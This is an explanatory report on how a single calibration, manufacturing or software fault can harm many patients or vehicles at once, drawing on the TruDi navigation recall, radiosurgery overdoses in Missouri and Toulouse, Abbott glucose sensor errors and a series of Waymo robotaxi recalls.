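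Real overconfidence would probably be less uniform than this. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time for most patients but only 80% of the time for one in ten, perhaps those with scarring from earlier surgery. Its overall accuracy is then 93.5%, which looks close enough to 95% to pass a casual inspection, even though the patients with scarring face four times the stated risk of a wrong outline.

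### The 2023 TruDi recall

On September 21, 2023, Acclarent began mailing correction notices to hospitals that used the TruDi navigation system. When two models of TruDi curette, an instrument for scraping out tissue, were used with version 2.3.1 of the system's software, the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), this could prolong surgery or lead to a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull.

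The recall covered 141 units across 29 states and Washington, DC. Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. It also asked them not to return the curettes, which suggests that the instruments were sound and the software had the wrong information about them. If so, a tip calibration error spread through a shared software release, and a registration that looked perfect would not have revealed it. The FDA record does not include enough technical detail to confirm this, or the size of the error in millimetres.

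The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change", and its record does not mention the machine-learning feature. An ordinary programming change could produce exactly this fault. The recall is therefore good evidence that one software release can make screens at many hospitals show an instrument in the wrong place, but it is not good evidence that a learned model caused the error.

The FDA still lists the recall as open, so some units have not yet been corrected or removed. The FDA can revise the stated cause until the recall closes. The record does not include the number of operations surgeons performed with the faulty combination.

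### Injury reports and lawsuits

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it was adding AI. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the system before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterward. According to the reports to the FDA, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head.

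Two of the patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain, and both sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in June 2022, and her suit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, Marc Dean. Dean operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Her suit claims that he had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify either claim. It found that Dean had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024.

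Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the alleged injuries.

Ralph's early legal efforts show how hard it can be for a patient to find out which step failed. Before suing, she wanted to question Acclarent to learn whether the fault lay with the surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during surgery, or the device and its AI. A trial court allowed this, but an appeals court overruled it in June 2024. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company would outweigh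 the burden. The court did not decide whether the device was defective.

The one software fault the manufacturer has acknowledged doesn't obviously explain Ralph's stroke, because the 2023 recall concerned a curette and her petition concerned a navigated balloon device.

Both suits were continuing in February 2026. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in an AI surgery case to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). The description fits Fernihough's suit, which she filed in that court.

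### Why the reports can't establish a cause or a rate

A jump from 8 reports to at least 100 looks alarming, and it certainly justifies an investigation. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems that people report

Only the rate of problems per operation measures how safe the system is. If surgeons performed five times as many operations after the change, and people were two and a half times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise from 8 to 100 without any change in safety. The system could also have become much more dangerous. Ten injuries in 5,000 operations would be 1 in 500, while ten in 100,000 would be 1 in 10,000. Reuters did not report how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi before or after the change.

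Publicity can affect the share of problems that people report. Morgan & Morgan, a US law firm, now advertises for patients who had complications after sinus surgery with TruDi, which may lead more people to file reports. The FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and that reports often lack detail and are not enough on their own to assign blame.

Even an accurate rate would not identify the cause. Version 2.3.1 was in use after Acclarent added AI, so some of the later reports could be about the curette fault. Surgeons also had trouble with navigation long before 2021. In its 2017 warning, the FDA linked accuracy errors to deaths and serious injuries, attributed the errors to many factors, and did not find that any one system was riskier than the others.

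The number of reports about a device can differ greatly from the number of errors its AI made. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one rhythm that the device had missed, and that some of the other reports were due to problems with data display. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has data that outsiders lack. Across all the products on the FDA's list of AI devices, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, at least 115 of which mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

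To find out whether TruDi's AI caused injuries, investigators would need to know how many operations used the AI and how many did not, for similar patients and with otherwise identical software. For individual cases, they would need saved data from each step, including the model's labels, the registration and the tracked positions. They could then see whether the model had drawn the artery in the wrong place, or had drawn it correctly while the software misplaced the instrument.

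### Recalls of AI devices in general

Recalls are firmer evidence than injury reports because the manufacturer has usually accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3%.

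Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the largest category, with 109 events covering about 935,000 units. That is an average of roughly 8,600 units per event, compared with about 585 for physical hazards. A few very large recalls may dominate the average, and many of these products have little in common with a surgical robot. Still, the difference fits the idea that a measurement fault tends to reach many machines.

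About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This route lets a company show that its product is similar enough to one already on sale, and does not require a trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Testing on patients may catch faults before release, but companies that test more may also be more careful in other ways.

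The study does not show how often the AI itself was at fault. Its categories come from the manufacturers' explanations, and a recalled AI device may have a faulty cable or a wrong label. It also counts each pairing of a recall with a device separately, so one problem can appear several times. But it leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it can miss shared faults that were fixed that way.

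Corrections can also take a long time. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

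## Calibration errors that reached many patients

Radiotherapy has the best-documented cases of one wrong calibration harming many people. These errors came from physicists who took bad measurements or misunderstood ordinary software, not from AI. Even the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine with faulty control software, did not use machine learning. In two calibration cases from the 2000s, one in the United States and one in France, each error affected one machine at one hospital rather than a fleet, but the hospital treated many patients using the same wrong numbers.

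Both hospitals offered stereotactic radiosurgery, which treats small targets in the brain with narrow, intense beams, often in a single session. Before the first patient is treated, a physicist measures how much radiation the machine delivers at each beam size. Planning software then uses those measurements to calculate every patient's dose.

### A detector wider than the beam

Physicists often measure a beam with an ionisation chamber, a small device that detects the electric charge radiation produces in air. If the chamber is wider than the beam, part of it sits in the much weaker radiation outside, and the reading comes out too low. The software then compensates for a weakness that doesn't exist:

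delivered dose / prescribed dose = true output / measured output

If the chamber shows only two-thirds of the true output, the patient receives 1.5 times the prescribed dose.

Measuring again with the same chamber would not reveal the mistake. If a doctor prescribes 20 gray (the unit of absorbed dose), the machine delivers 30, but the chamber shows two-thirds of that, so the physicist reads 20. A check with a wide beam would also pass, because the chamber measures wide beams accurately. A check that the machine's output hasn't changed since installation would pass too, because the output was steady.

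CoxHealth (2010), a hospital group in Springfield, Missouri, believes its chief physicist chose the wrong radiation-measuring chamber when it put its radiosurgery system into service in 2004. Of the 152 patients treated over the next five years, 76 received at least 10% more than the prescribed dose, and the average excess for those 76 was about 50%. The error affected only very small beams, so the other patients received doses that CoxHealth considered acceptable.

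Radiosurgery made up about half of one percent of the hospital's radiation treatments, and the results of its ordinary radiotherapy showed no sign of a problem. CoxHealth also said that staff had seen no symptoms of excess radiation that would have prompted an investigation. But Bogdanich and Rebelo (2010) report in *Stereotactic Radiosurgery Overdoses Harm Patients* that Terri Anderson, a patient treated in 2009, began having facial spasms after treatment. Medical physicists told them that more rigorous checks might have caught the overdoses.

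The error came to light because a second physicist trained on the system in September 2009 and the hospital began to question the original calibration. The hospital re-measured the beams, hired an outside group to confirm the new measurements, and then had another outside expert recalculate the dose for all 152 patients. Most of those results arrived on February 16, 2010, about five months after the hospital first suspected a problem.

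### Toulouse

The university hospital in Toulouse, France, had made a similar mistake in 2006, when its staff calibrated a new radiosurgery accelerator from the German company BrainLab using a detector unsuited to small beams. Between April 2006 and April 2007, 145 patients received treatment based on the resulting calibration file. Another 27 were treated with a different beam-shaping attachment, which the error did not affect.

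*Eléments d'analyse et recommandations sur l'accident de radiothérapie survenu au CHU* (2008), the official inquiry by IGAS and ASN, concluded that the hospital's checks could not have detected the problem. The team was working to a deadline it had set itself. It followed only the manufacturer's procedure, with no further safeguards, and consulted too little with more experienced centres, including one in Nantes that had just installed the same equipment. An engineer from the supplier was on site during the calibration, and the hospital and the supplier each thought the other had checked the measurements. The hospital wrongly believed that the supplier shared responsibility for verifying them.

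The manufacturer's role in the error is less clear. According to BioWorld, ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, noted that BrainLab's manual gave only general advice on calibration and left the configuration to the hospital's physicist. *Accident de radiochirurgie stéréotaxique au Centre Hospitalier Universitaire de Toulouse* (2008), a report by France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, attributed the error to the hospital's departure from BrainLab's procedure on a single point. But it added that people who did not specialise in dose measurement could have missed how important that point was.

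BrainLab found the error by chance when it compared the Toulouse file with those of other European hospitals. It told the hospital on April 17, 2007, and the hospital decided the next day to suspend treatment.

A single wrong calibration overdosed patients by widely varying amounts. Among the 33 patients treated for cancer that had spread to the brain, the excess averaged about 61% but ranged from 6% to 227%. IRSN found that the risk to healthy tissue was greatest for targets of about 5 cubic centimetres, and low or absent above 11. Patients with benign tumours on the nerves of the head had the worst outcomes, and some developed severe nerve damage. IRSN did not attribute any deaths to the overdoses.

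This variation also made the error hard to trace from the patients' symptoms. Doctors following normal practice would have looked at the dose to the brainstem, which showed no significant increase and no link to the complications. According to IRSN, the number of side effects would probably have led to the error being noticed, but only after three to five years. At 145 patients a year, roughly 435 to 725 people would have been treated with the wrong calibration by then.

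Ola Holmberg of the International Atomic Energy Agency saw "strong similarities" between the accidents in Toulouse and Missouri. The Toulouse accident was public more than two years before CoxHealth questioned its calibration, but Holmberg told Bogdanich and Rebelo that hospitals had no effective way to share such lessons.

### When the second check repeats the error

A check can repeat the original error even if it uses different software from a different company. The American Society for Radiation Oncology's *SRS Heterogeneity Correction and Commissioning* describes an anonymous example. A physicist at a clinic with a new radiosurgery system included the thick base plate under the patient's head in the dose calculation, assuming that the software would allow for the plate's density. The software instead treated the plate as water, so it overestimated how much radiation the plate absorbed.

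The clinic's second program also treated anything outside the patient's body as water, so the two programs agreed. A full rehearsal on a dummy patient didn't expose the problem either, because the clinic had left out the base plate.

A junior physicist who knew how the second program handled objects outside the body removed the base plate from its calculation, and the two results no longer matched. Investigators then found an unrelated error in the calibration data. The base plate error alone would have changed doses by about 15%, but the two errors together changed them by about 10%. Fixing only the calibration data would therefore have made the treatments less accurate.

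### Van Herk's margin recipe

Radiotherapists also have to allow for errors in aim. They usually treat a margin of tissue around the tumour, so that the tumour still receives enough radiation if it is slightly out of place. The physicist Marcel van Herk and his colleagues derived a widely used recipe for the width of this margin:

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ

- Σ is the standard deviation, across patients, of systematic errors. These arise while staff prepare the treatment and repeat at every session, as when the planning scan catches the tumour in an unusual position.
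- σ is the standard deviation of random errors, such as small differences in how the patient lies on the couch each day.

If both are 2 mm, the margin is 2.5 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 6.4 mm. The aim is for 90% of patients to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the target.

Systematic errors need more room because they leave the same edge of the tumour short of radiation at every session, whereas random errors blur the dose. The factor of 2.5 is used because 90% of patients will be within 2.5Σ of the planned position if the errors in each of the three directions have a standard deviation of Σ. The 0.7 approximates a longer expression that accounts for the beam's soft edge, which for a typical beam gives a margin of 5.9 mm rather than 6.4 mm. Halving the systematic spread would cut the 6.4 mm margin to 3.9 mm, while halving the random spread would cut it only to 5.7 mm. The recipe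 gives a minimum margin because it ignores rotations and changes in the tumour's shape.

The name "systematic" is partly misleading, because Σ describes how patients differ from each other and leaves out any offset they all share. If the lasers that staff use to position patients are 3 mm off, every patient shifts 3 mm in the same direction. The spread between patients is still 2 mm, so the recipe still gives 6.4 mm, but the share of patients within the 5 mm allowed for systematic error falls from 90% to about 68%.

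The clinic has to find and remove that offset separately. It could average the position errors of 40 patients, which would estimate the offset to within about 0.3 mm. This works only if the imaging system that measures the errors is correctly aligned. If engineers had aligned it to the faulty lasers, the average would be close to zero and the offset would remain. Similarly, a safety margin around a robot's path doesn't account for an error shared by every robot if engineers base the margin only on differences between robots.

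### Dose audits by post

A postal audit checks a hospital's radiation dose against an independent reference. A laboratory mails the hospital small dosimeters, typically capsules of crystal powder or thin glass rods, which store some of the energy they absorb from radiation. The hospital gives them a stated dose, such as 2 gray, and mails them back. The laboratory then heats the crystals, or shines ultraviolet light on the glass, and works out the dose from the light they give off. The IAEA and the World Health Organization have run a service like this since 1969, and they normally follow up differences of more than 5% between the stated and measured doses.

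The laboratory measures the dose without using the hospital's own chamber, so if the machine delivered 3 gray while the chamber showed 2, the audit result would be 3.

An audit can miss an error that occurs only in conditions it doesn't test. The usual audit uses a beam about 10 cm wide, so CoxHealth and Toulouse would probably both have passed. To catch their mistakes, the laboratory would have needed to test small beams with dosimeters narrower than the beam. The audits also depend on the laboratory's own measurement standard, so laboratories compare their standards with one another.

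Many ionisation chambers are open to the air, so physicists correct their readings for air pressure. A barometer that is 1% off shifts every dose measurement by 1%, which can introduce an error into every dose. ASN recommends using calibrated instruments to measure the pressure.

### What comparing sites can and can't find

Toulouse's error was easy to see once BrainLab had other hospitals' files beside it. A little algebra shows why this worked and when it would not:

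reading at a site = true value + common error + local error

When two sites measure the same quantity, subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true value and any error the sites share, leaving only the difference between their local errors. If 20 hospitals with the same equipment normally agree to within about 2%, comparing their readings immediately reveals one that is 30% low. The comparison can't reveal an error that makes all 20 read 30% low, because they still agree to within about 2%.

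The problem is worse when most sites are wrong. If 15 hospitals are calibrated 30% low and five are correct, the five look like outliers, and a manager who trusted the majority would change the only good calibrations to match the bad ones. Software that adjusts each machine in a fleet to match the average of the others would make the same mistake.

In June 2007, BrainLab warned of a 1.5 mm targeting error that arose when hospitals used its software with a particular head ring from another company. BioWorld reports that seven hospitals worldwide had bought this combination. If all seven had the same error, comparing them with one another would not have revealed it. BrainLab discovered the problem while installing a unit in Spain.

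Hospitals that share no files or software can also make the same mistake. At both CoxHealth and Toulouse, staff used a detector unsuited to small beams. If an operator sends the same instructions to every installation team, the same calibration error may occur at every site, even though each team takes its own measurements.

Comparing the machines in a fleet with one another is still useful and takes little effort, because it can pick out a worn sensor or a bent camera mount. To find an error that every machine shares, the operator needs a reference from outside the fleet, such as a surveyed marker at each depot or an object that another laboratory has weighed. As with the postal audits, the test has to cover the conditions in which the machines work.

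### Glucose sensors that read too low

A case from diabetes care involved far more devices, some of which sent their readings to an automatic controller. Continuous glucose monitors use a disposable sensor on the arm to estimate blood sugar from the fluid under the skin. Abbott (2025) announced on November 24 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, about half of which had already expired or been used. All came from one of several production lines. Abbott attributed the fault to manufacturing but did not describe the mechanism, so the measurement error was not necessarily a calibration mistake in the narrow sense. It was also not an AI failure.

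Abbott first reported 736 severe adverse events worldwide and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault. None of the deaths occurred in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths as of January 7, 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. Dividing 860 by 3 million would not give an injury rate, because the injuries were counted worldwide, the 3 million sensors were only those in the US, and many of those sensors worked properly.

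A false low reading prompts people to eat sugar or skip insulin, both of which raise their blood sugar further. Medical Brief's *Recalled glucose monitor linked to seven deaths* recounts a lawsuit over the death of Michael Ford, a Californian whose monitor stayed around 68 mg/dL. His son gave him sweet drinks, as doctors had taught him to do. Paramedics then measured 551 mg/dL, and Ford died the next day. Abbott's death count excludes Ford because the recall covered his sensor's production lot but not its serial number. Abbott says not every sensor in a lot was faulty.

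An automated insulin system can make the same mistake without a human decision. The controller reads the sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump to bring the reading to a target. Suppose the target is 100 mg/dL and the sensor shows half the true value. The controller reduces insulin until the display shows 100, when the patient's blood sugar is actually 200, so the record appears to show excellent control. With a larger error, the reading could stay below the target however high the true value rose, and the controller would keep insulin low. Real systems have limits and alarms omitted here, but an alarm that uses the same sensor is also affected by its error.

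In New Zealand, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* warned that false low readings could reduce insulin delivery for people using Ypso pumps with CamAPS, software that adjusts the pump automatically. Their glucose could become very high while the sensor still showed a low value. The country's health service had received reports of patients in intensive care with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. Pinnacle Health did not say how many of them used automated pumps.

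A finger-prick test is the best defence for an individual, because a blood glucose meter does not depend on the sensor. Abbott advised people to do this test whenever the sensor readings didn't match their symptoms. That advice relies on patients noticing something wrong, and automated systems appeal to them partly because they can pay less attention to their glucose.

Getting the faulty sensors out of use was also difficult. On November 28, 2025, New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, told health professionals that they did not need to contact patients, because patients would have received a message in the app (*Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)*, 2025). Pinnacle Health later reported that some users had apparently not received or understood the notifications, and that suppliers had probably sent out some affected sensors after the recall. Health workers began contacting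 about 1,800 users. A faulty production line can affect as many people as a faulty software release, but an update can't fix the sensors people already have at home.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In 2024, Abbott recalled other Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, and the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reported two injuries. A false high reading can lead a person or a controller to give too much insulin, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A designer therefore can't make the system safe just by having it give less insulin when a reading is in doubt.

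Stopping insulin can itself cause harm. Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Tandem Mobi pumps that wrongly detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user responded to an alarm. The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The injuries came from a protective response to a false alarm rather than from a calibration error.

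## How one software release changes every vehicle in a fleet

The operator of a driverless fleet can often repair every car within weeks with a software update, which could not repair the faulty glucose sensors in people's homes. An update can also spread a mistake to the cars. The clearest public example is Waymo, whose robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses in September 2025, after a change in how their software predicted other road users' behaviour.

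US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some set off again while the signals were still on.

### The release of August 20, 2025

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall report published by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An older feature of the driving software was meant to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 kept that feature but changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the older feature then moved the car.

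An invented example shows how this can happen, since the report does not include the actual predictions. Suppose the feature moves the car whenever the software puts the chance that a bus is waiting for the car above 50%. For a bus loading children, the old prediction method gives 30% and the new one gives 60%. The car now drives off, although nobody changed the feature or its threshold. The new method could be more accurate on average if it was right more often about city buses, so a test of the predictions alone might show an improvement. The feature was safe only because predictions for loading buses stayed below 50%, and an engineer working on the prediction method might not know that anything depended on that.

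Changing one part of a system can alter how the rest of it behaves, a problem that engineers at Google named "changing anything changes everything" in 2014. It is worse with learned models than with ordinary programs, because retraining can slightly shift a model's output in situations that nobody meant to change.

Waymo uses learned models to predict how road users will move, so one was probably involved here, but the report does not specify whether the change was new training or ordinary code. Neither the prediction method nor the older feature was obviously wrong by itself. Waymo's repair is consistent with this, since it ranked staying still for a school bus with its signals on above getting out of the bus's way.

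| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on too early, the first known case |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule |
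| November 5 | The first cars receive the repair |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| November 17 | All affected cars have the repair |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The repair reached the last car 56 days after the first known case. Waymo's monitoring had picked up that case, but its engineers recognised it as the first of a series only when they later investigated why the rate had risen. A single car that sets off too early could have met an unusual situation, so no one has reason to suspect the release until there are several cases. Waymo knows of no case from the weeks before the broad deployment, when many schools had already reopened but fewer cars would have had the new software.

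### What a "100%" defect estimate means

Waymo estimated on the recall form that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. Every car that ran the August release had the same code, so every car had the defect. A hardware recall can include many cars without the defect. For example, a carmaker that received a bad batch of bolts might recall 10,000 cars and expect to find weak bolts in 2% of them.

The estimate doesn't mean that every car drove past a bus, or that any car would do so every time. The 3,067 cars received twelve citations, so at most 0.4% of them were cited. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet received roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles it drove between the first citation and the last.

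As with the TruDi injuries, we can't calculate the risk from either number without knowing how many chances there were to fail, which here means how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Citations also undercount the failures, because a camera or an officer has to record the car. The first known failure did not lead to a citation.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. The agency reasoned that with so many miles of driving, other incidents had very likely happened already. Because the cars share software, one car's failure is much stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than one bad human driver is about other drivers.

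### Whether the school-bus repair worked

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on November 20, 2025, that five violations had occurred since the company's November 5 letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This is weaker evidence that the repair failed than it seems, because Waymo did not finish sending out the repair until November 17, and some of the five cars may not have had it yet.

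Later evidence gives stronger reason to doubt Waymo's repair. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on January 12. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and opening a query does not mean it has found that the repair failed.

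The January 12 incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

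The software had behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. So the November repair may have removed the August fault and still left other ways for a car to pass a bus. Counting violations can't distinguish that fault from other causes. NHTSA would have to examine the data from each car, and its query covers the causes of the later incidents.

Waymo responds that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, but also part of the spring term and the first months of the autumn term, so the claim, if accurate, is decent evidence that the problem has shrunk.

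Taking the cars off the road during school bus hours was a cruder measure, available throughout, that would have kept most of them away from the buses that triggered the fault. The Austin school district had demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. NHTSA asked Waymo by email whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined. It believed that the update already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

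### Several cars at one closed road

The school-bus incidents came a few at a time because each bus is a separate trigger. At a closed freeway, however, every robotaxi that takes the route meets the same signs and cones.

On April 11, 2026, one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives these numbers and Waymo's explanation, which is that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim also overrode a more important one. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started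 freaking out" near a point where all the lanes seemed to merge (The Washington Times, 2026).

Two Waymo cars had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

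Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", and it probably was. If the two collisions had been independent, the chance of both happening within minutes would have been tiny. But they had the same trigger, which was still on the road in Phoenix after the first collision. Waymo could have used the first car's mistake to protect the second only if someone had understood it and acted within those few minutes. Waymo later developed an update and installed it on all 444 affected cars between December 20 and January 12.

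### New faults and old ones

The recall reports also show how long the faulty software had been in use, and here the school-bus case turns out to be unusual.

| Recall | Vehicles | Software or systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles (filed February 2024) | 444 | March 2022 to December 2023 |
| School buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | August to November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | March 2022 to April 2026 |
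| Freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | March 2022 to May 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |
| Manual traffic control (November 2026) | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

Only the school-bus recall identifies a particular release in which the problem emerged. The towing, flood and construction recalls cover software going back to March 2022, which suggests long-standing gaps rather than faults introduced by a single update. Reverting to an earlier version would not have removed them. An earlier recall, which followed collisions with chains and gates, also covered a range of versions, including all software before a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

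An old gap in the software can become dangerous without a code change if the operator sends the cars somewhere new. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and five months later its cars were driving into freeway construction zones. Opening freeways to the whole service was rather like a software release, because it exposed thousands of cars to triggers they had rarely or never encountered.

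### The freeway repairs

Waymo tried to fix the freeway problem at least three times in 2026. After the April incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. Those measures should have helped in Phoenix, where the construction was planned in advance. The Bay Area incidents followed less than a month later, and Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist (2026)).

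On June 16, Waymo began installing a second, more extensive repair. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Remote assistants could also more easily help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, and all the cars had the update by June 29.

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall report, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction.

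If the eight earlier incidents had been scattered at random over those 37 days, a day with three or more would occur only about once in two years. But the days weren't equally risky, because roadworks are a shared trigger and some days have more of them.

Neither the June update nor the one in November prevented further incidents, but the June update may still have helped. Thirteen cars entered closed lanes or zones in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and eleven did so in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The fleet had grown by autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the autumn cars may have driven many more freeway miles. The rate per mile could therefore have fallen a good deal. The incidents may also have had different causes, as with the school buses.

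California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The DMV cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another that had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car slowing the traffic, briefly driving onto the shoulder before police blocked it (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo soon stopped freeway driving nationwide.

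On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One is for the closed-lane incidents, in which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The company was still working on a remedy at the end of November, so its vehicles are staying off freeways for now.

The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished that update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

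### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

Waymo's flood recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The sensors had worked, so the fault was in how the software used their data. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

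That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. All 3,791 vehicles had the new limits by the end of the day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No software repair could have been ready so quickly. But such limits work only if the operator can predict where the water will be, and a car that meets an unexpected flood still has the original fault.

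About a month later a Waymo stopped in flood water in Atlanta, and the company paused service there, as the Miami Herald reported. It also suspended service in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. The interim measure had begun as limits on particular roads and conditions, but by late May the company was suspending service across whole cities during storms. This was probably the safe choice, though it left riders in four cities without service because of a fault that mattered on a few flooded roads.

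### Recalls as a legal tool

A recall once meant that owners took their cars to a dealer. US law applies the same recall rules to software. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA, describe the remedy and tell the owners. Waymo owns all its cars, so it has no other owners to notify, and it sometimes files the report after the repair. It filed the school-bus recall 23 days after the last car got the new software, and the towed-truck recall five weeks after that update was finished.

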